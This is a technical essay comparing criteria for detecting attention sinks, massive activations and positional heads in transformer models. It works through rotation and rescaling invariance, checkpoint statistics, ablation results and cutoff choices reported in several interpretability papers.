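TVR made the peak six times smaller and the median four times smaller, so most of the change was in overall scale. Owen and colleagues report that the ratio of peak to median is still above 1,000, although the rounded median is consistent with any ratio from about 940 to 1,570.

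The KV-bias row is harder to reconcile with the rule, because looking only at the peak gives the opposite conclusion. The peak hardly moved, and Owen and colleagues conclude that the method failed. But the median nearly quadrupled, and if the two numbers come from the same layer, this version has no massive activations by the definition they adopted, because the ratio is 488. The DyT row is a different case. A model without normalisation is sensitive to scale, so the rescaling argument does not cover it.

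### Rotating the coordinates

Rescaling the activations doesn't change the ratio, but rotating the coordinates can, even though a rotation preserves a vector's length. For example, one rotation in four dimensions turns (8, 0, 0, 0), which has one extreme coordinate, into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has none.

Rotating the entire residual stream need not affect what a model computes. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking models, relies on a theorem to this effect. RMSNorm divides by a quantity that depends only on the vector's length, so for a rotation matrix $Q$ with inverse $Q^\top$,

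$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xQ)\,Q^\top = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$$

To apply the theorem, an engineer first merges the gains $w_j$ into the matrices that follow them, because the gains scale each coordinate separately and a rotation mixes coordinates. The engineer then rotates the embeddings and everything that the blocks write, and builds the inverse rotation into the matrices that read the stream. Some older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out one direction, so an arbitrary rotation no longer works. It adds that *SliceGPT* first rewrites such a model in an equivalent form with RMSNorm.

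The two largest values in LLaMA2-7B show how much a rotation can hide. Suppose that 2,622 and 1,547 belong to the same token and that its other coordinates are negligible. The length of the vector is

$$\sqrt{2622^2 + 1547^2} \approx 3044$$

LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, and some rotation spreads this length evenly over all of them, giving each a magnitude of 3,044/64, or about 48. The token then fails the cutoff of 100. It also fails the ratio test with either median, since 48 is about 240 times a layer median of 0.2 and equal to the token's own median. The model's predictions and attention weights are unchanged, so any sink is still there.

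Engineers routinely apply such rotations. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to remove outliers from their activations so that 4-bit numbers can represent them, and *DFRot* (2024) refines the rotation to handle tokens with massive activations. Someone who applied the 100/1,000 rule to a rotated model might conclude that its massive activations were gone, even though the rotation had changed only the coordinates.

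The dependence on coordinates is a fault only for some purposes. Quantization stores individual coordinates, so an engineer needs to know which values are extreme in the coordinates the software uses. Training also repeatedly puts the extremes in a few fixed coordinates when the architecture would allow them to be spread out, which is worth explaining. Chen and colleagues cite work that attributes such outliers partly to optimizers that adjust each coordinate separately. But evidence that a token has a special role in the computation shouldn't disappear under a change that leaves the computation intact.

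Mao and colleagues offer a measure without a cutoff, which they call the concentration degree. They take the share $p_i$ of a vector's squared length that each coordinate contributes and compute

$$R = \log d + \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

This is zero when all coordinates have the same magnitude and $\log d$ when only one is non-zero. The LLaMA2-7B vector above has shares of 0.74 and 0.26, so it scores about 7.75 out of a possible 8.32, but it scores zero after the rotation. The concentration degree therefore avoids the cutoff and the dependence on scale, but it still depends on the choice of coordinates. Comparing the length of a token's vector with the typical length in the same layer could avoid all three problems, since neither rescaling nor rotation changes that comparison.

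### Twenty of 24 checkpoints

Chen and colleagues ran the largest test of the 100/1,000 rule on recent models, using 24 checkpoints from eight families. Every checkpoint processed the same 5,000 texts, which included code, mathematics, web pages and Chinese, and averaged about 3,900 tokens. A checkpoint passes if any coordinate of any token in any layer is greater than 100 and also greater than 1,000 times that token's median. Of the 24 checkpoints, 20 passed.

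One of the four that failed is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its peak activation of 7,968 is almost 80 times the absolute cutoff and higher than any value Sun and colleagues list for their three models. It fails because the median within the same token is 13.9, so the peak is about 574 times the median. Chen and colleagues describe its activations as large but relatively dense.

"Dense" may be the wrong word, because a vector can fail the ratio test even when one coordinate holds almost all of its squared length. Suppose that the token has 2,000 coordinates and that all except the peak follow a bell curve with a median magnitude of 13.9. Together, those other coordinates would hold just over 1% of the vector's squared length.

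The layer's median would probably have given a different result. The same table lists 1.37 for the "Top 10%" of activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, far below the median of 13.9. A set's median can't exceed its top-10% value, so the two columns must describe different sets. The percentile column presumably covers the whole layer, since Chen and colleagues recorded such statistics for each component of the model. If so, the layer's median is at most 1.37, the ratio is at least 5,800, and Qwen2.5-1.5B passes the rule as Sun and colleagues wrote it.

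The other failures are three of the four Qwen3.5 checkpoints. Chen and colleagues attribute them to a general suppression of activation size, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because shrinking every activation equally would leave the ratio unchanged. Qwen3.5-9B has a peak of 956 and a median of 3.42, a ratio of 280. The older Qwen3-8B has a similar median, 3.14, but a peak of 17,664, so the peak has shrunk in the newer model while ordinary activations have not. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's peak of 132 also exceeds 100, but its ratio is only 184. In Qwen3.5-0.8B the peak of 122 comes from the output of the final normalisation, so the residual stream may never reach 100.

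Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-9B therefore get the same result for different reasons. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a very large peak, but the same token's other coordinates are also large for that model. Qwen3.5-9B has an ordinary median and a modest peak. Chen and colleagues prefer to report the maximum itself, partly because an engineer would want to distinguish these two cases.

Two of the checkpoints counted as passing have peak-to-median ratios below 1,000 in the published table. The ratio is about 59 for gemma-2-2b (a peak of 2,992 and a median of 50.5) and about 742 for Qwen3.5-27B (a peak of 167 and a median of 0.225). Chen and colleagues don't explain either case.

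Both classifications may still be correct. A checkpoint needs only one passing coordinate, and the table shows a layer containing one for each model that passes. If the table gives the largest value in that layer, the coordinate that passes could belong to another token with a smaller peak and a much smaller median. Gemma-2-2b has a top-10% value of 2.34, so if that column covers the whole layer, the ratio to the layer's median is at least 1,279. For Qwen3.5-27B, the top-10% value of 0.445 guarantees a ratio of only 375, which doesn't establish a pass. The published values support 18 passes under the stated criterion and leave two unexplained. Owen and colleagues also found that gemma-2-2b has massive activations only when the start token is present, which complicates its classification.

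The count is also sensitive to the cutoff of 1,000. The results below come from dividing the published peak by the published median for each of the 24 checkpoints.

| Ratio required | Checkpoints above it |
|---|---|
| 500 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 2,000 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 5 |

Ten checkpoints have ratios between 2,000 and 3,000, so a cutoff within that range would separate models that are very similar on this measure. A cutoff of 1,000 is better, but gemma-2-9b and gemma-2-27b pass it by small margins, with ratios of 1,104 and 1,293. Every median in the table is above 0.1, so here too the cutoff of 100 excludes nothing that the ratio cutoff of 1,000 would admit.

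Chen and colleagues checked whether a few unusual texts had produced the peaks. For four models, they drew five samples of 1,000 texts and five of 2,000 from the original 5,000, and repeated the full measurement on each sample. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was at most 10.1% with 1,000 texts and 8.2% with 2,000. Peaks differ between models by a factor of several thousand, so this is good evidence that their order of magnitude is stable.

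The check is weaker evidence about passing and failing. Its samples overlap because they come from the same 5,000 texts, so they look more alike than samples of fresh texts would. It also covers only the peak, not the ratio. A 9.4% fall in the peak would put gemma-2-9b below 1,000. Since one passing coordinate anywhere is enough for a pass, adding texts could raise the count of 20 out of 24 but never lower it.

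Passing the rule also doesn't show that a model depends on its massive activations. Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing test on a range of models that pass. LLaMA-2-7B collapsed again. On Wikipedia text, the perplexity of Falcon-7B rose from 10.9 to 110, but that of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, rose only from 6.08 to 6.23. They found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would damage.

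Whether a model passes the rule also doesn't reliably predict how well it quantizes. Chen and colleagues stored the activations of eight models as 8-bit integers and measured the resulting error. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which fails the rule, had by far the least error, but two other Qwen3.5 models that also fail it had substantially more. The spread of values within a layer therefore matters as well as the peak.

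### Cutoffs for image, video and audio tokens

Work on image models often uses the norm (length) of a token's whole vector. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Darcet and colleagues found tokens with unusually high norms in parts of the image that contain little information. These tokens disappeared when they added registers, which are extra trainable tokens that belong to no part of the image.

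Unlike a ratio of coordinates, a vector's length changes when the residual stream is rescaled but not when it is rotated. A length cutoff that separates the long tokens in one model therefore has no particular meaning in another. Anyone who reuses the cutoff in a new model should check it against the distribution of lengths there, or divide each length by the typical length.

Sun and colleagues looked instead at individual coordinates in image models. They found a handful of massive activations in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, always in the same coordinates but in patches that varied from image to image. In a third model, MAE, one coordinate was large for every token, and they did not count it as massive. That seems right, but the 100/1,000 rule doesn't require it, because the rule doesn't limit how many tokens may have the large value.

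Massive activations are distinct from outlier features, an older term for coordinates that are large at many tokens. A coordinate is an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 sequences. LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them has massive activations.

The separation between massive activations and outliers does not hold in every model. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied models that take video, audio and text together. In Qwen2.5-Omni, coordinate 458 reaches about 19,000 at a single token near the start, a clear massive activation. The same coordinate also exceeds the outlier threshold at 87% of tokens. This overlap undermines another test for sinks, which Yoo and colleagues take from Kang and colleagues'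 work on image-text models.

The Kang test uses a fixed set of coordinates $D_{\text{sink}}$, known to be extreme at sink tokens in the underlying language model. For each token it takes the largest of these coordinates and divides by the root mean square of the token's vector. The token is a sink if the result reaches a threshold τ, normally 20:

$$\max_{j \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x(j)|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x(k)^2}} \;\ge\; \tau$$

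In Qwen2.5-Omni, the test flagged a larger share of tokens in deeper layers, including tokens that showed the object a question was about. In video-SALMONN2+, another model of this kind, it flagged nearly all of the 11,140 tokens in the final layers.

Yoo and colleagues then tried to fix the test by raising τ. The table gives the share of input tokens that the test flagged, as a range across four sets of questions about videos.

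| Threshold τ | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0–15.3% | 24.5–33.3% |
| 25 | 1.3–2.5% | 11.4–16.4% |
| 30 | 0.03–0.13% | 6.0–8.3% |

Raising τ from 20 to 30 reduces the share of flagged tokens about a hundredfold or more on the 3B model, but still leaves thousands flagged in a sequence of 100,000 on the 7B model. A τ tuned to give a sparse, plausible set of sinks on the 3B model would therefore give a very different result on the 7B model. The 100/1,000 rule found a single sink token in both models without adjustment.

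Part of the difference between the two models may arise because a fixed τ is stricter for vectors with fewer coordinates, which smaller models usually have. A coordinate that reaches τ accounts for at least $\tau^2/d$ of the vector's squared length, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With 3,584 coordinates, the width Yoo and colleagues give for Qwen2.5-Omni, a τ of 20 requires a share of 11% and a τ of 30 requires 25%. With 2,048 coordinates, the same thresholds require 20% and 44%. Using the share itself as the cutoff would remove this effect, though perhaps not the whole difference.

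A more serious problem is that dividing by a token's own root mean square discards the size of its activations relative to those of other tokens, and no choice of τ can fix this. For example, a token with a coordinate of 19,000 and a root mean square of 413 scores 46, and so does a token with a coordinate of 190 and a root mean square of 4.13. Where the coordinates in $D_{\text{sink}}$ are large for most tokens, as in Qwen2.5-Omni, many ordinary tokens will therefore score about as high as the real sink.

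An intervention by Yoo and colleagues supports this reading. On a benchmark of questions about sound and video, the unmodified model was 71.6% accurate. Accuracy fell to zero when they set the coordinates in $D_{\text{sink}}$ to zero at the one token that passes the 100/1,000 rule. It was 71.1% when they did this at every other token flagged by the τ test, and 69.9% when they did it at one randomly chosen flagged token. Differences of a point or two are probably noise, since changing one random token lowered accuracy slightly more than changing nearly all of them, but the drop to zero is far larger.

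They also tried keeping only the token with the highest score in the τ test. Their method for improving answers turns the output of attention heads towards the sink's value vector, which requires identifying the sink. The method improved average accuracy in six of eight comparisons when the 100/1,000 rule identified the sink, but accuracy fell below that of the unmodified model in all eight when the top-scoring token from the τ test was used. The τ test therefore ranks tokens badly in these models, and changing its cutoff would not fix the ranking.

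The table shows how each measure responds to three changes. The first two need not affect anything the model computes. The third makes one token stand out, which a test for sinks should detect.

| Measure | Rescale every vector | Rotate every vector | Lengthen one token's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate, against 100 | changes | changes | changes |
| Largest coordinate ÷ layer's median | unchanged | changes | changes |
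| Largest coordinate ÷ token's own median | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Sink coordinate ÷ token's own root mean square (τ test) | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Token's length, against a fixed number | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Token's length ÷ typical length in the layer | unchanged | unchanged | changes |

Only the relative length is unaffected by both harmless changes but affected by the third. Its weakness is that a vector can be long without having any extreme coordinates, and Sun and colleagues set out to describe extreme coordinates. To decide whether a token is special, a paper could report both the relative length and the ratio to the layer's median. If both were high, this would show that the token stands out in any choice of coordinates and that a few numbers account for it in the model's own coordinates.

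## When attention and activation criteria disagree

Attention criteria and activation criteria usually pick out the same tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the first token passes the 0.3 attention cutoff in most heads and also has the model's largest activations. But a model can have sinks without massive activations, and training can raise one measurement while lowering the other. Neither measurement captures how a sink affects the model's output.

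### How a large activation produces a sink

Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced the usual link between attention sinks and extreme activations in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks write extreme values into a few coordinates of the first token's vector (block 4 of 64 in Llama 2 7B, block 14 of 72 in Qwen3 8B). Because the first token attends only to itself, the rest of the text can't affect how the early layers process it, which helps explain why almost any token in that position triggers the extreme values. Blocks near the end of the model subtract these values.

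The attention blocks in between read a normalised copy. Leaving the gains aside, RMSNorm gives a vector with 4,096 coordinates a length of 64. Suppose again that LLaMA2-7B's two largest values, 2,622 and 1,547, belong to the same token. Normalisation turns them into about 55 and 33, while a typical coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004. A head computes a key by multiplying each coordinate by a row of its key matrix and adding the results. Ignoring signs, the first token's key is therefore close to

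$$k \approx 55\,w_a + 33\,w_b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows for the two extreme coordinates. The ratio between the extreme values hardly varies from prompt to prompt, so the key hardly varies either. If a head's queries lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys, the head has a sink. Other heads in the same layer may not have one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer, after which the vectors keep a stable direction that constrains later attention.

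Once the extreme values dominate the vector, making them larger barely changes the normalised vector. If both doubled, they would still normalise to 55 and 33, and the typical coordinate would shrink from 0.004 to 0.002. The size of a massive activation is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the sink.

The causation may run the other way during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) starts from the gradient, the derivative of the training loss from which an optimizer computes its adjustments. Every later token that attends to the first token sends part of its gradient back through it, so gradients pile up at a sink. Normalisation limits how much of this reaches the token's original vector $x$:

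$$\|g_x\| \le \frac{w_{\max}\,\|g_y\|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

Here $g_y$ is the gradient at the normalised copy, $g_x$ is the gradient at $x$, $w_{\max}$ is the largest gain, and rms is the root mean square. Doubling the vector's length halves the limit. On this account, the sink forms first, and the large activation then grows because it damps the gradient.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, summarise the main test of this account, in which a modification called V-scale weakened the gradient flowing back through the value vectors. This suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. They also removed large coordinates from a sink token's vector one at a time. The product of the gradient and the vector's rms stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 whichever coordinate they removed, and removing the largest changed the rms by only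 about 5%. The damping evidently depends on the length of the whole vector, so a sink token could have this damping even if no single coordinate is extreme enough to pass the 100/1,000 rule.

### Training one without the other

To separate the two effects, Shangwen Sun and colleagues changed one group of settings at a time in their 7-billion-parameter models, which they normally trained on 100 billion tokens. They measured the sink rate on 64-token prompts and counted a head if any position in the first half of the prompt passed a cutoff of 0.3, so a sink that moved a few places would still count.

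Their normalisation experiments changed how large values build up and what happens to them afterwards. Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm to each block's output, which prevents the block from outputting a huge value. A variant with QKNorm applies the input normalisation only to queries and keys. DynamicTanh, which Owen and colleagues also tried, acts on each coordinate separately, so one enormous coordinate cannot shrink the others.

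The last column shows the highest median activation at which each model's peak would still be 1,000 times the median.

| Training setting | Perplexity | Sink rate | Peak activation | Peak above 100? | Median must be at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 | yes | 3.8 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 | yes | 0.52 |
| Sandwich with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 | no | 0.09 |
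| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 | yes | 0.15 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 | yes | 12.3 |
| Loss on positions 1,024–4,096 only | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 | yes | 38.5 |
| Loss on positions 2,048–4,096 only | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 | yes | 7.2 |

The two criteria disagree about the QKNorm model. By the attention criterion, 42.0% of its heads have a sink, close to the baseline's 46.0%. By the activation criterion, it has no massive activations, because its peak of 92 is below the threshold of 100. The table gives one figure per setting with no spread over repeated runs, so the small difference in the percentage of heads with a sink may be noise, but the fortyfold fall in the peak is much less likely to be noise.

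DynamicTanh is a less clear case under the 100/1,000 rule. Its peak of 153 passes the absolute cutoff, yet Shangwen Sun and colleagues treat its massive activations as eliminated. They don't report medians, but the model's median would have to be 0.15 or less to pass the ratio test. The smaller DynamicTanh model that Owen and colleagues trained had a median of 1.8, so this one probably fails the rule. Even so, 61.0% of its heads have a sink on the first token, the highest rate in the table. Something other than massive activations must therefore make that token's key distinctive, and a test based on massive activations would miss all of these sinks.

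Turning off weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, tripled the peak activation but lowered the sink rate from 46.0% to 33.8%. Ranking the two models by peak activation would therefore reverse their order by sink rate. Some of the increase in the peak may only reflect growth of the whole residual stream, which normalisation largely cancels. When McClendon and colleagues continued training a model without weight decay, the median activation kept rising, whereas with weight decay it fell by 11% even at a constant learning rate. If the median of the 7-billion-parameter model had risen above 12.3, a peak of 12,275 would fail the ratio test.

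The last two models come closest to having massive activations without sinks. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained them to predict only tokens far into the text. In the last model, the peak activation was almost twice the baseline's, but only 1.2% of heads had a sink. They conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. However, they measured the sink rate on 64 tokens, and this model was never trained to predict at such early positions. Its heads may have sinks at the positions where it was trained to predict. The evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations is therefore stronger than the evidence that massive activations can exist without sinks.

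A gate on the attention output reduces both the sink rate and the peak activation, but the size of each reduction depends on the gate, so this isn't clear evidence of a single effect. The per-channel gate lowered the sink rate to 4.5% and the peak to 202. With one gate per token, shared by all heads, the peak fell to 316 but the sink rate was still 31.2%. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) suggests that the gate weakens each later token's contribution to the gradient at the sink's value vector, which can happen even if the attention weights stay the same. Massive activations could therefore shrink before the sinks do.

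### Looking at the key instead

If massive activations are only one way to produce a sink's key, the key itself may be a better thing to measure. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* tests this in image-text models. Its detector compares each image token's key $k_j$ with the key $k_t$ of the text sink, the text position that receives the most attention from the question. It first subtracts the average image key $\bar k$ from both:

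$$c_j = \cos(k_j-\bar k,\; k_t-\bar k)$$

The paper compares this cosine with size-based measures, using the attention criterion (100 times an even share, outside the target) as the reference. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink ranks above a randomly chosen other image token (0.5 is chance).

| Feature used to detect sinks | Mean over seven models | Lowest in any model |
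|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the text sink's key | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Long residual-stream vector | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Short key vector | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Short value vector | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Vector length identifies image sinks well in the Qwen3-based models but not in Google's Gemma-4. Gemma-4's image sinks receive 63% to 81% of the attention within the image at the layer where they are strongest, yet their vectors are at most about twice the median length. In the smallest Gemma-4 model, the AUC is 0.25, so most other image tokens have longer vectors than the sinks.

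The cosine detector does much better. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 it finds every attention-defined sink over a wide band of thresholds (a recall of 1.0). Its precision, the share of flagged tokens that are such sinks, is about 0.6 in Qwen3-VL and 0.8 in InternVL3.5. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags about seven tokens per image in Qwen3-VL-8B. Four of these exceed the cutoff of 100 times an even share of attention, and the other three receive 10 to 100 times an even share and have keys just as closely aligned.

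On Gemma-4, precision stays below 0.5, so many of the image tokens whose keys are closest to the text sink's key are not the ones that draw the most attention. The AUC can still be 0.99 because sinks are rare. The smallest Gemma-4 model has about 2.6 sinks among roughly 1,080 image tokens, so a sink that ranks above 99% of the other tokens still has about 11 tokens ahead of it. If a paper reports only the AUC, readers can't tell whether the detector picks out the right tokens.

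The evidence for the key direction also includes an intervention. At one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, across 20 images, the flagged tokens received 68% of the attention within the image. Removing the component of their keys along the text sink's key lowered this to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their share from zero to 97%. The paper reports similar results for three other models, one of which needed a correction because its image keys all have a large offset. The paper does not include this test for Gemma-4, so the evidence that an aligned key causes high attention covers only models with full attention.

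### How much of the attention reaches the output

A sink with a short value vector contributes little to the output, however much attention it receives. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention, and all other value vectors have length 1. If the first token's value vector has length 0.05, the head's output has length at most 0.145. If that vector has length 1, the first token alone contributes a vector of length 0.9. The attention criterion gives the same result in both cases.

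Real models include both extremes. The table shows how much the image sinks contribute at the layer where they are strongest.

| Model | Sinks' share of attention within the image | Length of their contribution ÷ length of head's output | Cosine of output with and without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
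| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

A ratio above 1 means the other tokens' contributions partly cancel the sinks'. Removing the sinks' contribution barely changes the output's direction in Qwen3-VL-8B, but in Gemma-4-E2B the new direction is almost unrelated to the original.

When the paper removed the sink direction from Qwen3-VL-8B's image keys throughout the model, accuracy on a visual search benchmark stayed at 73%. The text sink took over much of the attention, and its share rose from 57% to 67%. This shows that the model can do without the image sinks while the text sink is available. Deleting the first tokens from StreamingLLM's cache was a harsher test because it left no sink to take over.

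In most of Gemma-4's layers, the question's tokens cannot attend to the text sink because those layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. In the paper's test, shrinking the images so that the whole prompt fitted in the window reduced the attention on the strongest image token to a third or less of its previous level. Much of that attention moved to the text before the image, but little of it went to the text sink. Gemma-4's image sinks therefore seem to result partly from the window.

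It is less certain whether Gemma-4's answers depend on these sinks. The same key edit changed the 12-billion-parameter model's output probabilities far more than those of the full-attention models, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. But the edit left most of the sinks' attention in place, so it isn't a clean test of removing them. On another benchmark, the edit hardly changed the output probabilities, and the paper has no explanation for the difference.

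### Whether a sink head is idle

Researchers sometimes call a head with a strong sink "dormant". The reasoning is that the first token's value vector is nearly zero, so a head that attends mostly to it must output almost nothing. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They compared six ways of finding idle heads:

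| Score for each head | Possibly idle if |
|---|---|
| Average attention weight on the first token | high |
| Average entropy of the attention weights (how spread out they are) | low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | low |
| Average length of all value vectors | low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | low |
| Average length of the head's output | low |

Each score also has a version divided by its average over all heads in the same layer. This division, called layer normalisation, is unrelated to the LayerNorm step inside a model. It accounts for differences in scale between layers, since a value vector of length 1 may be among the longest in one layer and among the shortest in another.

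To compare such different quantities, they computed every score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and found the cutoffs that would select 5%, 10% and so on up to 30% of heads. They then used these cutoffs to select heads separately for each prompt and set the outputs of those heads to zero. They measured how many heads they could zero out while keeping the model's accuracy within 1% of the original.

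Selecting heads by attention to the first token allowed 4.61% of them to be removed on average, compared with 12.18% for the best other score in each model. In eight of the 14 models, the best score was the average output norm relative to the layer. The gap was widest in the OLMo-2 models, where the instruction-tuned version could lose 19.54% of its heads by the best score but only 1.46% by first-token attention. In three models, first-token attention allowed slightly more heads to be removed than any other score.

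Choosing the best of 11 scores on the same benchmark used for the comparison exaggerates the gap, so it is fairer to choose one score in advance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report results for relative output length alone in three models. It averages 8.60%, against 2.64% for first-token attention, so the advantage does not come only from choosing the best score after seeing the results.

The scores also select different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, with each score set to flag about 10% of heads, fewer than 19% of the heads flagged by any value, output or entropy score were also flagged for first-token attention. Random selection would give about 10% overlap.

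The OLMo-2 experiment shows that first-token attention is a poor way to rank this model's heads, but it does not isolate the heads with strong sinks. Selecting 15% of heads in the instruction-tuned model required a first-token attention cutoff of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande (a test of pronouns) and 0.265 on PIQA (questions about everyday physics). All three are below 0.3, so some of the heads removed at that setting for high first-token attention would not have a sink by Gu and colleagues' criterion. The score also ignores a second sink that OLMo-2 has later in the text. The cutoff for relative output length varied much less, from 0.435 to 0.473.

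This test favors the length of the output vector as a criterion, because zeroing a short vector changes the residual stream less than zeroing a long one. Later layers could amplify a small difference, so the result wasn't guaranteed, but it is less surprising than a success for first-token attention would have been.

Zeroing also can't distinguish a head that responds to the text from one that adds the same vector every time. Replacing the head's output with its average, as Mingjie Sun and colleagues did with massive activations, would separate the two cases.

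High attention to a position doesn't show that the head is idle, because the position's value vector may have a large norm or the head's remaining attention may be useful. High attention also doesn't show that the position matters, since Qwen3-VL-8B gives 70% of its attention within the image to unnecessary tokens.

### A label that only describes

A researcher could reply that the term "sink" was never meant to describe a function. The sink rate is defined entirely by attention weights, and a statement about where attention goes can be true and useful regardless of what effect that attention has. Xiao and colleagues, for example, only needed to know which tokens to keep in the cache.

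In image models, sinks make an attention map an unreliable record of which parts of an image the model used, even when they have almost no effect on the answer. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* used attention maps to choose part of an image to enlarge and show to the model again. Over 28 pairings of a model with a benchmark, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 points with the sinks removed, which required only a purely descriptive criterion.

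The reply works as long as the author's claim is only descriptive. Calling a head "dormant" claims more than that, as does Su and colleagues' requirement that a sink carry little information. Both claims need evidence from value vectors or head outputs, and preferably an ablation on the task in question. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected heads by first-token attention, they could remove 31% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with almost no loss of accuracy on PIQA, but only 1% on MMLU.

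## Criteria for positional heads and positional neurons

Researchers label attention heads and feed-forward neurons "positional" much as they label sinks, by comparing a score with a cutoff. A head's score measures how consistently it attends at a fixed distance, such as one token back, while a neuron's score measures how closely its activity follows a token's absolute position.

### The largest weight and the average weight

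In their 2019 study of translation models, Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on one particular relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this position was −1 or +1, the word just before or just after. (The heads were in encoders, which have no causal mask, so a token can attend to later ones.)

Work on language models more often uses the previous-token score, which averages the weight that each token gives to the one before it:

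$$P = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A_{i,i-1}$$

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, treats this as a standard detector and credits it to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the previous token and at most 0.1 to any other. (This requires at least seven visible tokens, because the weights must add up to one.) The previous token always has the largest weight, so the head passes the largest-weight rule with a score of 100%. But its previous-token score is 0.4, so it fails a cutoff of 0.5. The table includes two more hypothetical heads.

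| Attention pattern | Largest weight on previous token | Previous-token score | 90% rule | Cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to the previous token, at most 0.1 to any other | 100% | 0.40 | passes | fails |
| 0.95 to the previous token for 60% of tokens, none for the rest | 60% | 0.57 | fails | passes |
| 0.5 to the first token, 0.4 to the previous token | about 0% | about 0.40 | fails | fails |

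A head like the one in the last row could realistically occur in language models, where a sink often takes the largest weight. It gives the previous token as much attention as the head in the top row does, yet the two get opposite extreme scores under the largest-weight rule. Leaving the first token out of the comparison would fix this. Voita and colleagues similarly ignored the end-of-sentence symbol in their other measurements.

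A head with a high enough previous-token score always passes the largest-weight rule. Any weight above 0.5 must be the largest, and a head that averages 0.95 must give the previous token more than 0.5 for at least 90% of tokens. But a head can pass the largest-weight rule with a very low previous-token score, because the largest weight can be tiny when attention is spread over many tokens.

The two criteria probably agreed on the positional heads that Voita and colleagues found. In each of these heads, the largest attention weight averaged above 0.8 and fell on a token other than the chosen neighbour at most 10% of the time, so the neighbour's average weight was at least 0.7. The criteria should disagree mainly on heads whose attention is more spread out.

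Cutoffs for the previous-token score vary widely. Li uses 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in different analyses, all far below 0.5. The 0.05 cutoff needs checking against prompt length, because a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.059 on 64 tokens and 0.035 on 128. On the 64-token prompt, such a head would pass without favouring the previous token.

### Heads in models with rotary encoding

GPT-2 and OPT add a trained vector for each token's absolute position to its embedding. Most recent models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key at several frequencies, by angles that grow with the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them. A third scheme, ALiBi, adds a distance-dependent bias to the scores.

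Li compared previous-token heads in seven models that cover all three schemes. For each head, Li combined the query and key weights into one matrix and measured the imaginary share of its eigenvalues' total size, which is a sign of rotation. The five strongest previous-token heads in each rotary model typically ranked between the 79th and 89th percentiles of that model's heads on this measure. In the other models, the top five ranked between the 14th and 26th percentiles.

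The choice of cutoff affects some results. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has trained position vectors, heads with a previous-token score above 0.1 appeared more rotational than the rest, with an effect size of 0.34. When the cutoff was raised to 0.2, the effect size was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Li's main comparison avoids this problem by ranking heads instead, and it separates rotary from non-rotary models whether it uses the top one, three, five or ten heads. But ranking alone doesn't show that any of these heads attends much to the previous token.

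Li also tested the function of previous-token heads, which record what came before each token. Later induction heads use this record to continue a repeated pattern, predicting "B" after "A B … A". In all three rotary models, removing the rotational part of the scores in a previous-token head chosen in advance eliminated induction. This is much stronger evidence for a positional role than the attention score alone, though it covers only one head per model.

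*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) identifies positional heads in Gemma 7B by their use of the highest rotary frequencies. Some of these heads attend to the current token and others to the previous one.

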